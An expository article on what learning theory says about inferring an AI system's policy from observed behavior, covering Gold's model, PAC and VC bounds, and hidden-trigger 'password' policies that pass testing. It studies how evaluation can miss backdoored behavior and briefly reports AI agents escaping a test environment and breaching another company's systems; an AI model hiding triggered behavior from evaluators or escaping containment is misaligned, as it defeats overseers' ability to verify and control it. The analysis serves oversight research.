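# Learning-theory limits on inferring an AI's policy from observed behavior

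## What an overseer wants to know, stated as a learning problem

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what can be inferred about an unknown rule from a limited number of examples. Its founders had in mind problems such as learning a language from sentences, but the theorems apply to any unknown rule, including the one an AI system follows. An overseer is anyone who has to predict or certify how such a system will behave, such as its developer, an outside auditor or a regulator. Like the learner in these theorems, an overseer has a record of some of the behavior and wants to infer the rest.

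Evaluation leaves out nearly all the queries that language models receive in use. An evaluation set typically holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

### Policies, transcripts and policy classes

A policy is the rule that maps what a system has seen so far to its next action, or to probabilities over its possible actions. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) represents what the system has seen as an interaction history, h = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ), a finite sequence of observations and the actions that followed them. The policy assigns a probability to every action, given the history and any side information the system has at that moment. This definition ignores the system's internals, so two networks with different weights have the same policy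 if they give the same probabilities for every input.

A chatbot fits this setup directly. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) treats a language model simply as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. The history is the text so far, and the action is the next token, or the whole reply if the overseer prefers a larger unit.

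An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Its history also contains the results of its tool calls, and its actions include editing files and sending network requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that a typical run can involve hundreds of such calls, which depend on or change files and services outside the conversation. An agent's later inputs therefore depend on its earlier actions, and an overseer who wants to pose the same situation twice has to recreate those files and services as well as the prompt. A self-driving car's history consists of sensor readings, and its actions are steering, braking and accelerating.

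The transcript is the finite record of inputs and responses that the overseer has observed, such as saved conversations, an agent's command log, or the data from a test drive. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes a query that returns the probability of every action in a given state from one that returns a single action sampled from those probabilities. An ordinary chat window returns only the sampled action. Jones and colleagues found that many queries a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of producing the harmful answer, so the overseer can't tell from one refusal how the policy treats even that input.

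A trigger is an input, or a set of inputs, on which a policy departs from its usual behavior. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, models a trigger as a hidden yes-or-no variable that the system computes from its input. When the variable is "no", the outputs match those of a safe system exactly. A trigger can arise without anyone planting it. One of Srivastava's examples is a car whose test data contain hardly any snow, bought by someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

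The last component is the policy class, the set of policies the overseer considers possible before observing any behavior. Shihab and colleagues call theirs the audited deployment class and suggest it could contain all policies that depend only on the current state, all deterministic policies, whatever a specified training pipeline produces, or a certified family. The training pipeline is the natural choice for a real system, but it is hard to use because nobody can yet write down which policies a given pipeline could have produced.

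### Three aims

"Knowing what the system will do" can mean three things, and arguments about testing often slide between them.

The most demanding goal is to identify the whole policy, that is, to single out one member of the class. Santos-Grueiro defines verification in this sense, calling a hypothesis about a system verifiable under a test regime only if no other hypothesis would produce the same distribution of observable data. Full identification is sometimes more than anyone needs. Shihab and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, which doesn't specify what the policy would do in states it never reaches. They treat policies that differ only in those states as equivalent. An overseer can do this too, as long as the system never reaches those states once it is in use.

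A weaker aim is to predict the policy on most inputs and tolerate mistakes on a small share of them. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning formalizes this aim. Golowich and colleagues pursue a version of it for language models. Their algorithm outputs a model whose distribution over texts is close to the original's, but it guarantees nothing about any particular text. Estimating how often a system misbehaves is a similar aim, because it also allows a margin of error.

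The overseer may instead want to know whether the policy has one property, such as "never gives instructions for making chlorine gas". The answer is yes or no. One set of working instructions refutes the claim, but a transcript with no such instructions establishes it only under assumptions about the inputs nobody tried.

An overseer who identified the policy could, in principle, answer the other two questions as well. Predicting the policy on most inputs is not enough to decide whether it ever does something, since the exceptions may be exactly the cases that matter. At a billion queries a day, predictions that are right 99.99 percent of the time are wrong 100,000 times. But an overseer can sometimes decide a property while knowing very little else about the policy, because one bad reply is enough to show that a "never" claim is false. So neither a theorem that rules out identification nor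 a good average score determines whether a safety property can be decided.

All three aims concern actions. Inferring goals is a different, harder problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) start from an observer who already knows a person's policy perfectly. They split the policy into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions, and show that any reward function fits the policy when paired with a suitable planner. For example, someone who competently pursues a goal acts just like someone who pursues the opposite goal and gets every choice backwards. Preferring simple explanations does not remove the ambiguity, because some of the absurd pairings are among the simplest. The proof does not require the policy to be human. An overseer who wants to infer an AI's goals, and not only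 its actions, therefore needs assumptions that behavior cannot supply.

### Four kinds of access

How much an overseer can learn depends on how the transcript is produced. An overseer who only watches sees the system respond to inputs that other people chose, in whatever order they arrive. Without a time limit, this is identification in the limit, in which the learner must eventually settle on the right hypothesis but need not know when that has happened. With random sampling, the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The same log file could fit either setting, depending on what is assumed about where the inputs came from. An overseer who treats a haphazard log as a random sample is assuming the inputs were drawn independently from a fixed distribution, whether or not they notice.

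An overseer who can query the AI chooses each input and can base that choice on earlier answers. An overseer who can read the internals has access to the network's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an output.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) sets out a similar hierarchy for programs that predict risks. In its example, a medical board audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board tries to tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn according to the program's estimates.

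- On the lowest rung it has only patient files with outcomes.
- Next it also sees the program's estimate for each of those patients.
- Then it may run the program on any patient it likes, including ones not in the files.
- At the top it reads the code.

A program can withstand the two lower kinds of scrutiny while being only moderately more complex than the board's tests. Dwork and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions about computation, that no such moderate bound holds for the two upper kinds. They take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query a program instead of giving them its past predictions.

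People who work on AI audits usually classify access differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast black-box access, where the auditor can only query the system and see its outputs, with white-box access to its inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and documentation. These labels are useful, but "black-box" groups together watching, sampling and asking, and the theorems for those three differ enormously. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also consider levels of access between black-box and white-box, on a scale that runs from the bare output to the logits (the raw scores behind the output probabilities) and then inward one hidden layer at a time. They also vary the number of queries and the auditor's computing power, and find that an auditor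 can sometimes make up for a lack of one resource with more of another.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside auditors' access is often limited to a query interface and depends on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which investigators could not even query the main model involved. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days and seven questions agreed in advance.

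### Testing and use

The evaluation distribution is how often each kind of input appears in testing, and the deployment distribution is how often it appears in real use. They differ because test writers, unlike users, pick prompts for being difficult or likely to provoke a failure. Williams and colleagues tried to reduce this difference by replaying the openings of real ChatGPT conversations to a new model before its release, and analyzed about 1.3 million conversations in all. But they caution that usage changes with new applications, world events and the seasons, so last month's traffic only approximates next month's.

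Total variation distance puts a number on the gap. Take any event, such as "the input shows a snowy road", and compare its probability under the two distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any event can produce:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. If snow makes up 1 percent of test driving and 90 percent of one owner's driving, the distance is at least 0.89. The distance limits how much the probability of any event can differ between testing and deployment, and failure is such an event. A policy that fails on 2 percent of test inputs can therefore fail on at most 2 percent plus the distance in deployment. With a distance of 0.05, that limit is 7 percent, but with 0.89 it is 91 percent, which is too high to be useful. This is a worst-case limit, and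 a large distance does no harm if the system handles snow well. Before release, however, the overseer has no deployment data from which to compute the distance.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three things that any inference from tests to deployment needs: a representative test distribution, a large enough sample, and some reason to think that a pass reflects a general property of the system rather than familiarity with the test items. Even if the distance between the test and deployment distributions is exactly 0, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a test of 1 million, as Williams and colleagues say of their own method.

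### Why a record alone predicts nothing

Suppose a deterministic policy chooses one of two actions on each of N possible inputs. There are 2^N such policies. Observing the action on a new input rules out half of the policies that remain, so 2^(N−m) are left after m different inputs. On any input not yet observed, half of the remaining policies choose one action and half choose the other.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use an example with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds is left with four possible rules for which bowls are tasty, and each untasted kind is tasty under two of them and not under the other two. Tasting a seventh kind leaves two rules but does not help predict the eighth, which is tasty under only one of them.

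This makes identification impossible until the overseer has seen every input. It also keeps the overseer from establishing that the policy is never unsafe, because if all m observed actions were safe, exactly one of the 2^(N−m) remaining policies is safe on every input. Predicting the policy's actions on most inputs looks more feasible, since inputs already seen count toward the score, but only while the record covers a good part of the input space. Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the standard theorem. If the sample covers at most half of the inputs, then for every learning method there is some rule for which, with probability at least one in ten, the method errs on at least a tenth of all inputs. The proof averages over all possible rules. A guess about an unseen input is wrong half the time on average, and at least half the inputs are unseen, so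 the expected error is at least a quarter. A chatbot's overseer cannot observe anywhere near half of the inputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method can learn from data alone in every situation. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems in the 1990s, drew the broader conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly reject. The equivalence depends on giving every possible rule the same probability, which amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. Besides data, a method needs a bias. Many standard methods take one explicitly, as a class of hypotheses that the user supplies, and their guarantees are relative to that class.

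The counting argument shows that an overseer can predict nothing from a finite transcript without restricting the policy class, either by excluding some policies or by treating some as less likely than others. It does not show that AI systems are unpredictable. The restriction must come from outside the transcript, and the guarantee no longer holds if the actual policy lies outside the class. The theorems of learning theory establish which restrictions suffice, with what kind of access, and how much data and computation they require.

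### The password policy

A small class of policies is enough to compare the answers. Each input is a string of 20 bits, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the system does something safe or unsafe on each. The overseer knows that the policy is safe on every string except possibly one, the password. The class therefore contains 1,048,577 policies, one for each possible password plus one that is safe on every string. Without this restriction, there would be 2^1,048,576 possible policies.

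The class closely resembles one that Shihab and colleagues use in their proofs, where every policy earns the same reward and each differs from the usual behavior on a single branch out of many. The overseer's task is easier here than in practice because the inputs are short, the responses are deterministic, and the overseer knows exactly what form the trigger takes.

Identifying the policy means naming the password or establishing that there is none. Predicting it on most inputs means saying what it will do on nearly all strings. Deciding the property means determining whether the policy is ever unsafe. An evaluation might draw strings uniformly from the million, while in deployment someone who knows the password can send it at will. An overseer would reach a different verdict on this class by each of four methods: watching, sampling, asking and reading the internals.

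## What endless observation can reveal

E. Mark Gold analyzed learning from endless observation in a RAND Corporation memorandum of 1964 and an article of 1967. Gold's definition remained a popular formal model of learning until PAC learning arrived in the 1980s, as Shafer (2021) recounts in *Language Identification in the Limit*. Gold's negative results also apply to real overseers, who have limited time, because a class that can't be learned from endless observation can't be learned from limited observation either. The positive results may hold only when observation never ends.

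### Gold's model

In this model, a language is any set of strings. The learner starts with a class of possible languages, one of which is the target, and receives an endless sequence of items. After each item, it guesses a language. The learner identifies the target in the limit if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then names the target every time after that. To identify a class, the learner must do this for every language in the class and for every order in which the items could arrive.

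Gold distinguished two kinds of data. A text contains only strings in the language (positive examples), and each of them appears at least once. An informant presents every possible string, labeled by whether it belongs to the language.

Overseers encounter both labeled examples and data with only positive examples. Someone who sees inputs together with a deterministic policy's responses has labeled examples, because a safe response to a prompt also shows that the policy does not give an unsafe one. A file of conversations that reviewers approved contains only positive examples of acceptable behavior. User complaints are positive examples of prompts that cause trouble, but a lack of complaints about a prompt doesn't show that it is harmless, since perhaps nobody has tried it. A chatbot that picks its replies at random also yields only positive examples, because seeing the replies it gives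 never shows that some other reply has zero probability.

### Why positive examples are not enough

Gold's best-known theorem concerns any class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Let the strings be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the infinite language be the set of all of them. Any learner that identifies every finite set will fail on some text for the infinite one.

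1. Show the number 1 over and over. This is a legitimate text for {1}, so the learner must at some point guess {1}.
2. As soon as that happens, show 2 over and over. If this went on forever, the whole sequence would be a text for {1, 2}, so the learner must at some point guess {1, 2}.
3. Continue with 3, then 4, moving on each time the learner guesses exactly the numbers shown so far.
4. Every stage ends after finitely many steps, so every number eventually appears and the complete sequence is a text for the infinite set. The learner has guessed a finite set at every stage, which makes infinitely many wrong guesses.

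So no learner can identify the whole class. The proof holds however the learner works, so more computing power would not help. A learner that always guesses the set of numbers seen so far identifies every finite set, and one that always guesses "all numbers" identifies the infinite set. No learner can do both because positive examples never contradict a guess that is too large. If the target is {1, 2, 3} and the learner guesses "all numbers", every further example fits.

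The difficulty disappears if each number is labeled as in or not in the language. The learner can guess "all numbers" until it sees a number labeled "not in the language", and from then on guess the set of positive examples seen so far. If the target is finite, such a number must eventually appear, and the guess is right once all the members have appeared too.

### Angluin's tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin characterized the classes of languages that a learner can identify from positive examples. In the version given by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, every language L in the class must have a tell-tale. A tell-tale is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can reasonably guess L, because no proper subset of L in the class fits the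 data.

In one example class, the languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The set {6} is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because the only languages in the class that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is a proper subset of the multiples of 6. A learner can identify this class by guessing the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. After seeing only 12, it guesses "multiples of 12". If 30 comes next, it changes its guess to "multiples of 6", and it keeps that guess if it is correct.

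The general method is to guess the first candidate on a list that fits the data and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. The data eventually rule out any earlier candidate that lacks a string of the target, because that string appears at some point. They never rule out an earlier candidate that contains the whole target and more, but its tell-tale never fully appears, because the target would then be a smaller language containing that tell-tale, which the definition forbids.

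Gold's class fails the condition because any finite set of numbers is itself a smaller language in the class. Kalavasis and colleagues describe another failing class that is closer to an overseer's problem. It contains the set of all numbers and, for each number i, the set of all numbers except i. If the numbers stand for inputs and each language for the inputs that a policy handles safely, this is the password policy with no limit on input length. Any finite collection of safe inputs the overseer has seen also fits a policy whose password is outside that collection, so no method can identify this class from safe examples alone.

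### When every input comes with a label

An overseer can infer far more from a complete labeled stream, in which every possible input eventually appears with the policy's response. If the policy is deterministic and the candidate policies are countable, meaning that they fit on a list, even an endless one, the overseer can use identification by enumeration. In this method, the overseer guesses the first policy on the list that agrees with every observation so far.

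Suppose the true policy is number 500. Any earlier policy that differs from it gives a different response to at least one input. That input eventually appears, and the overseer then permanently rules out the earlier policy. Once all of these policies are ruled out, number 500 is the first one left, and no later observation can contradict it. By then, the overseer has held at most 499 wrong hypotheses.

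The class can include every policy that a computer could carry out, because every program is a finite string of symbols and all programs can be listed in order of length. A finite record still leaves unseen inputs open, as the counting argument shows, but Gold's definition does not require the learner's guess to be correct at any particular step. If a policy chooses its actions at random, the label on each input would have to give the probability of every action, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

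The method also assumes that the overseer can check any program against the transcript, but no computer can do that for all programs. Some programs never finish on some inputs, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that is still running will eventually finish. Gold proved that no computable learner can identify every computable function, even from complete labeled data.

No learner can identify every computable function, even from endless observation. A short argument shows this using functions whose values are 0 or 1. Suppose a learner could identify all of them, and that it has seen finitely many values and guessed a program. The values could continue with 0s forever, or with a 1 and then 0s forever. Both continuations are computable, and no single program is right about both, so the learner must eventually change its guess on at least one of them. Simulating the learner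 on both continuations until it changes its guess, keeping the values up to that point, and repeating the process produces a computable function. The learner changes its guess infinitely often on this function, so it never settles on a program for it, which contradicts the assumption.

This obstacle matters less for neural networks. A network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so the overseer's computer could run every candidate to the end. If the architecture and the numerical precision of the weights are fixed, the class of candidates is also finite. An agent that writes and runs its own code is harder to handle because that code may never stop.

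A real overseer lacks the data that endless observation would provide. At a billion new prompts a day, working through the 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens would take 10^461 days. Users also repeat popular requests and may never type a given trigger. An agent's actions help determine which situations it meets, so its behavior in some situations may keep others out of the log. When developers replace a model, the existing log covers only the old policy. Even with a complete log of responses, somebody must still judge which were unsafe.

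The true policy must also be on the list. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026) gives an example of how inference from randomly drawn examples can fail when it isn't, even though every language in the class has a tell-tale. For any deterministic method that succeeds whenever the truth lies in the class, there is some distribution outside the class on which the chance of error is close to one half or higher at infinitely many sample sizes.

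### Claims that observation can refute but not verify

One instance of X, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, refutes the claim that a system never does X. No finite transcript verifies that claim if some inputs are missing from it and the class contains a policy that does X on one of them. One instance also verifies the opposite claim, that the system does X on at least one input, but no number of harmless responses refutes it.

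The overseer can still end up with the right answer about whether X ever occurs by answering "never" until it does and "sometimes" from then on. If every input eventually appears, the answer changes at most once and is correct in the limit. This works for any policy and requires no list of candidates. But the overseer cannot tell when the answer "never" has become reliable, and a developer or regulator who must approve a release needs an answer by a certain date. To certify "never" on that date, the overseer needs something besides the transcript, such as an assumption that excludes the remaining bad policies or an argument from the system's internals.

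An overseer cannot settle some claims even in the limit of endless observation. Suppose a developer claims that a system does X on only finitely many inputs, and the overseer assumes nothing about the policy. The observations could omit X until the overseer agrees with the developer, then include one instance of X, then omit it until the overseer agrees again, and so on. If the overseer agrees infinitely often, X occurs infinitely often, so the claim is false and the overseer is wrong each time they agree. An overseer who eventually stops agreeing is also wrong, because X never occurs again and the claim is therefore true. If the policy is known to belong to a countable class, an overseer with unlimited computing power can identify it and deduce whether the claim is true.

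A learner can converge on the right hypothesis without knowing it. Someone who has seen 12 and 30 and guesses "multiples of 6" may be right, but if a 9 appears later, the guess will have to change to "multiples of 3". Kalavasis and colleagues make the same point about algorithms that generate strings. Nobody can confirm that such an algorithm's set of outputs has stopped changing without seeing the whole infinite run, however long the set has stayed the same.

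A long record without mistakes does not rule out a later mistake either. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, study learners who must produce new strings of an unknown language instead of naming it. They distinguish the total number of mistakes from the time of the last one. In their example, two candidate languages have exactly n strings in common. A learner can safely produce these shared strings for n steps, but it must then choose a string that belongs to at most one of the languages, and an adversary can make either choice wrong. The learner makes only one mistake, but it does so after n correct steps, and n could be a million. For a class of N languages, the paper gives an algorithm that makes at most log₂ N mistakes. An overseer could therefore know that very few mistakes remain without knowing when they will happen.

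### Detecting false outputs

Developers want to detect automatically whether a language model ever produces false statements, or "hallucinations". Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, put this question into Gold's framework. Let K be the set of true statements and G the set of statements the model can produce. The detector knows only that K is one of a countable collection of candidates. It receives an endless text of true statements and can ask at each step whether the model produces particular statements. It succeeds if its verdict on whether G lies within K is eventually correct and stays correct.

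Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a collection exactly when a learner could identify the collection from positive examples. Building the detector from the learner is simple. The detector runs the learner to get a current guess at K, then searches a growing list of statements for one that the model produces and the guess excludes. Once the guess is right, the search eventually finds any false output.

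The other direction turns a detector into a learner. The learner takes each candidate that fits the examples so far and submits it to the detector as if it were a model's output. If a candidate contains every true statement and some false ones, positive examples can't rule it out, but the detector eventually rejects it. A candidate that lacks some true statement is eliminated when that statement appears in the examples. The learner guesses the first candidate that survives both tests.

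Detection is always possible when errors are labeled. In this version, the detector receives every possible statement labeled true or false, and it outputs "hallucinates" once it finds a false statement that the model produces. That verdict is final, but a verdict of "does not hallucinate" always remains provisional, as does "never does X".

In their abstract, Karbasi and colleagues call detection from correct examples alone "fundamentally impossible" for most collections. Their theorem rules out only a detector that is eventually right about every model and every candidate truth, even if the model has just one false output among infinitely many. A detector that finds most errors could still exist, and they suggest studying whether one can at least recognize when the density of false outputs exceeds some threshold. Their example of an impossible collection, the collection of multiples, is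 mistaken because that collection meets Angluin's condition, but the theorem does not depend on the example.

The positive result has been taken as support for training models with human feedback. It doesn't fully apply there, because the proof needs a label on every possible statement, and human raters label a tiny fraction. The contrast with learning from approved examples alone is still useful to an overseer. A set of approved behaviors, however large, does not in general show the limits of what is acceptable, so the overseer also needs examples of unacceptable behavior.

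### Producing only safe outputs

A developer who wants a system to stay within acceptable outputs may not need to identify the full set of them. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) showed that generating is easier than identifying. For any countable collection of infinite languages, its algorithm eventually produces only new strings of the target language, from positive examples alone. The algorithm works through a list of the languages, looking for those that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier language that fits. It then takes a new string from the last one it finds. Eventually the target is among the languages it finds, and any found later on the list lie inside the target. The new string therefore belongs to the target, even though the algorithm may never settle on which language that is.

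In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) study the case where some strings in the target language K are harmful. Their learner sees examples from K and from a harmful language H, each labeled with its source. They first prove that no method can always identify the safe language, which consists of the strings in K that are not in H.

In the proof, K can be the set of all integers, with the even numbers from 0 upward harmful from the start. An adversary presents examples until the learner names the remaining integers as the safe language, then reveals that −1 is also harmful. Once the learner adjusts the guess, the adversary reveals −2, and so on. A learner who stops adjusting is wrong from then on, while one who always adjusts is wrong infinitely often, because in the end every negative number is harmful and only the positive odd numbers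 are safe. Gold's difficulty returns here because the harmful examples are positive examples of the harmful language. They don't provide a full set of negative labels, since a string that has not yet appeared as harmful may still do so.

Safe generation is at least as hard as identification. A safe generator must produce new safe strings if there are infinitely many, and output a special symbol otherwise. Given one language as K and another as H, a learner could eventually tell from the generator's output whether the first lies inside the second. The proof works without the special symbol, even if the generator may output any string when nothing safe exists, because the learner can check whether that string belongs to the first language and not to the second. A learner could use this test to sort candidates from smaller to larger and always guess the smallest that fits, which avoids guesses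 that are too large. A method that always generated safely would therefore yield a method that always identified the language, which Gold proved cannot exist.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also show that explicit descriptions of K and H would not be enough, because deciding whether any safe string exists can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. The task becomes possible if every pairing of a candidate K with a candidate H leaves infinitely many safe strings. A chatbot may well meet this condition, since safe strings never run out if it can always decline in some new wording and declining is acceptable under every candidate. But a chatbot that only ever declines would then count as a safe generator.

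### Overseers simpler than the system

Overseers may soon have to predict systems far more complex than any method they can write down. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved a theorem about endless sequences of 0s and 1s that seems to make this hopeless. A policy can be represented as such a sequence by putting its inputs in a fixed order and writing 1 wherever the policy does X and 0 elsewhere. A predictor reads the sequence so far and predicts the next digit, and it has learned the sequence if from some point on it is always right. The complexity of a sequence (its Kolmogorov complexity) is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements it.

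For any computable predictor p, there is an infinite binary sequence that p predicts wrongly at every step. Each digit is the opposite of the one p predicts from the digits before it. The program that writes this sequence consists of p and a few fixed instructions for flipping digits, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.

Suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It cannot learn the sequence just constructed, so that sequence must have complexity greater than n. So p's own complexity is at least n, minus a constant. Legg also shows that a predictor of complexity n plus a small logarithmic term is enough.

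A simple overseer can still predict some complex systems, because the theorem is about learning every sequence up to some complexity, and an overseer needs to learn only one. A million random digits followed by 0s forever form a very complex sequence, but a predictor that always answers 0 is right from the million-and-first digit on. Legg also describes a single small predictor that learns any sequence for which some program writes the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large enough. At the nth digit, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and follows the first one that matches the data. The sequences it fails to learn are practically impossible to compute, so no AI system in use could produce one.

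The real limit on that predictor is computation, since it needs about 6 × 10^60 steps by the hundredth digit. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, so unless the network compresses well, the predictor would not test the right program until it had received a comparable number of digits.

Legg notes that the digit-flipping argument also works if complexity includes running time. A system with slightly more computing power than the overseer could run the overseer's predictor and do the opposite. An overseer with less computing power than the system therefore has no method that works for every possible system. To exploit this, a system would have to contain the predictor or something equivalent, and the proof gives no reason to think ordinary training produces one.

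An overseer who has a copy of the model has a predictor exactly as complex as the system. The overseer can run the copy to find out what the system does on any given input, but still has to choose which inputs to test.

### The password policy

An overseer who watches forever can identify the password policy. The class has 1,048,577 members, and every finite class meets Angluin's condition, because a tell-tale needs only one string to distinguish its language from each smaller language in the class. If the overseer can see the responses, they can guess "no password" until an unsafe response appears, and they will make at most one mistake.

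But nothing limits how long that mistake can take to appear. The guess "no password" becomes certain only when all 1,048,576 strings have appeared. In Gold's model, inputs can repeat and no string has to appear by a given time, so after ten million safe responses the next input could still be the password. If inputs never repeated, the mistake would appear within 1,048,576 observations, the same number needed to test every string. The overseer is worse off if the record lists only the inputs that the system handled safely. If a password exists, it never appears in that record, and the overseer never learns whether the missing string is unsafe or just hasn't appeared yet.

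The same result holds for 200-bit passwords. The class then has more than 10^60 members, but the overseer would still be right in the limit.

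## What random samples can reveal

In Gold's model, an input can be missing from the record for any length of time, so its absence from a long record proves little. Random sampling adds the assumption that every input in the record is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An input that makes up 1 percent of the distribution then has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of not appearing in a thousand draws. The overseer can therefore calculate in advance how many samples a conclusion needs, but every conclusion allows for some error and applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples.

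### PAC learning

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the model later called PAC learning. Valiant wanted learners that succeed on any distribution of examples and finish in a realistic number of steps. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) leaves computing time aside and considers only how many samples a learner needs. In that version, a class H of policies is PAC learnable if there is a learning method such that, for every error tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some sample size m gives the method a probability of at least 1 − δ of outputting a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs. The same m must work for every distribution and every policy in the class.

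Every learner needs these two allowances. The definition lets the learner fail with probability up to δ, because an unlucky sample might consist of a single input repeated m times. It also permits an error of up to ε, because even a representative sample misses some fine details of the distribution.

Every finite class H is PAC learnable. Suppose the policy is deterministic and belongs to H, and each example in the sample shows an input labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The learner may output any policy in H that agrees with the whole sample.

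1. Call a policy bad if it disagrees with the true one on more than a share ε of inputs. Each sample has a chance greater than ε of exposing the disagreement, so a bad policy survives m samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad policies. The chance that at least one of them survives is no greater than the sum of their individual chances, |H|e^(−εm).
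3. If that number is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ no bad policy survives, and the learner can safely pick any policy that does. Solving for m gives the sample size:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the overseer accepts errors on 1 percent of inputs and a 5 percent chance of an unlucky sample. The password class has 1,048,577 members, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 13.9. Adding ln 20, about 3, and dividing by 0.01 gives roughly 1,700 samples.

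For a neural network, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest counting the weight settings that a computer can store. A network with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits, so the class has at most 2^(128 billion) members. The formula then gives about 9 trillion samples, which would take 24 years to collect at a billion queries a day. This estimate depends on how the computer stores the weights, so halving their precision would halve it even if the network's behavior barely changed. That many samples always suffices, but a particular learner on a particular distribution may need far fewer.

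The required number of samples depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so doubling the number of candidate policies adds just 69 samples at this tolerance. Raising confidence by cutting δ from 5 percent to 0.005 percent adds only about 700. Improving accuracy takes many more, because reducing ε by a factor of ten multiplies the whole requirement by ten.

If the true policy may lie outside H, the learner can still aim for an error within ε of that of the best policy in H. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² samples are enough for this weaker goal. For the password class, that is about 350,000 samples instead of 1,700. Even then, the learner's hypothesis may be poor if every policy in H is a poor match.

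If the distribution changes while the overseer collects the sample, the finite-class bound still holds for the average of the distributions, provided the draws are independent. Gonen (2014) proves this in *Understanding Machine Learning Solution Manual*. A year of logs can therefore support a conclusion about that year's average mix of queries, but not about next month's. Messages from the same conversation aren't independent, so an overseer should count each conversation as one sample.

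### VC dimension

Counting policies doesn't work for infinite classes, and it can overstate the difficulty of learning finite ones, because two different policies may act alike on almost all inputs. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses a different measure of size, the VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed for statistics. A class shatters a set of inputs if its policies produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers on that set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters sets of every finite size.

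Suppose a chatbot refuses a request about medication exactly when the dose falls within some range, and the overseer doesn't know the range. For any two doses, every pattern of refusals is possible. For three doses, the chatbot can't refuse the lowest and the highest but answer the middle one. The class of such policies therefore has a VC dimension of 2, even though it has infinitely many members.

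Blumer and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. A learner that outputs any policy in the class that is consistent with the sample succeeds once the sample size reaches the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε).

They also proved a lower bound, using the counting argument that rules out prediction without a restricted class. If d inputs that the class shatters are equally likely, the learner can only guess the answers on those missing from the sample. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, every learner needs at least 0.88d samples for some distribution and some policy in the class.

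A class of |H| policies has a VC dimension of at most log₂|H|, because shattering d inputs takes 2^d different policies. The password class could therefore have a dimension of up to 20, but its actual dimension is 1, which makes it about the easiest class for an overseer by this measure. Any single string can be safe or unsafe, but no policy in the class is unsafe on two strings, so no two strings can be shattered.

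### Learning the policy and missing the password

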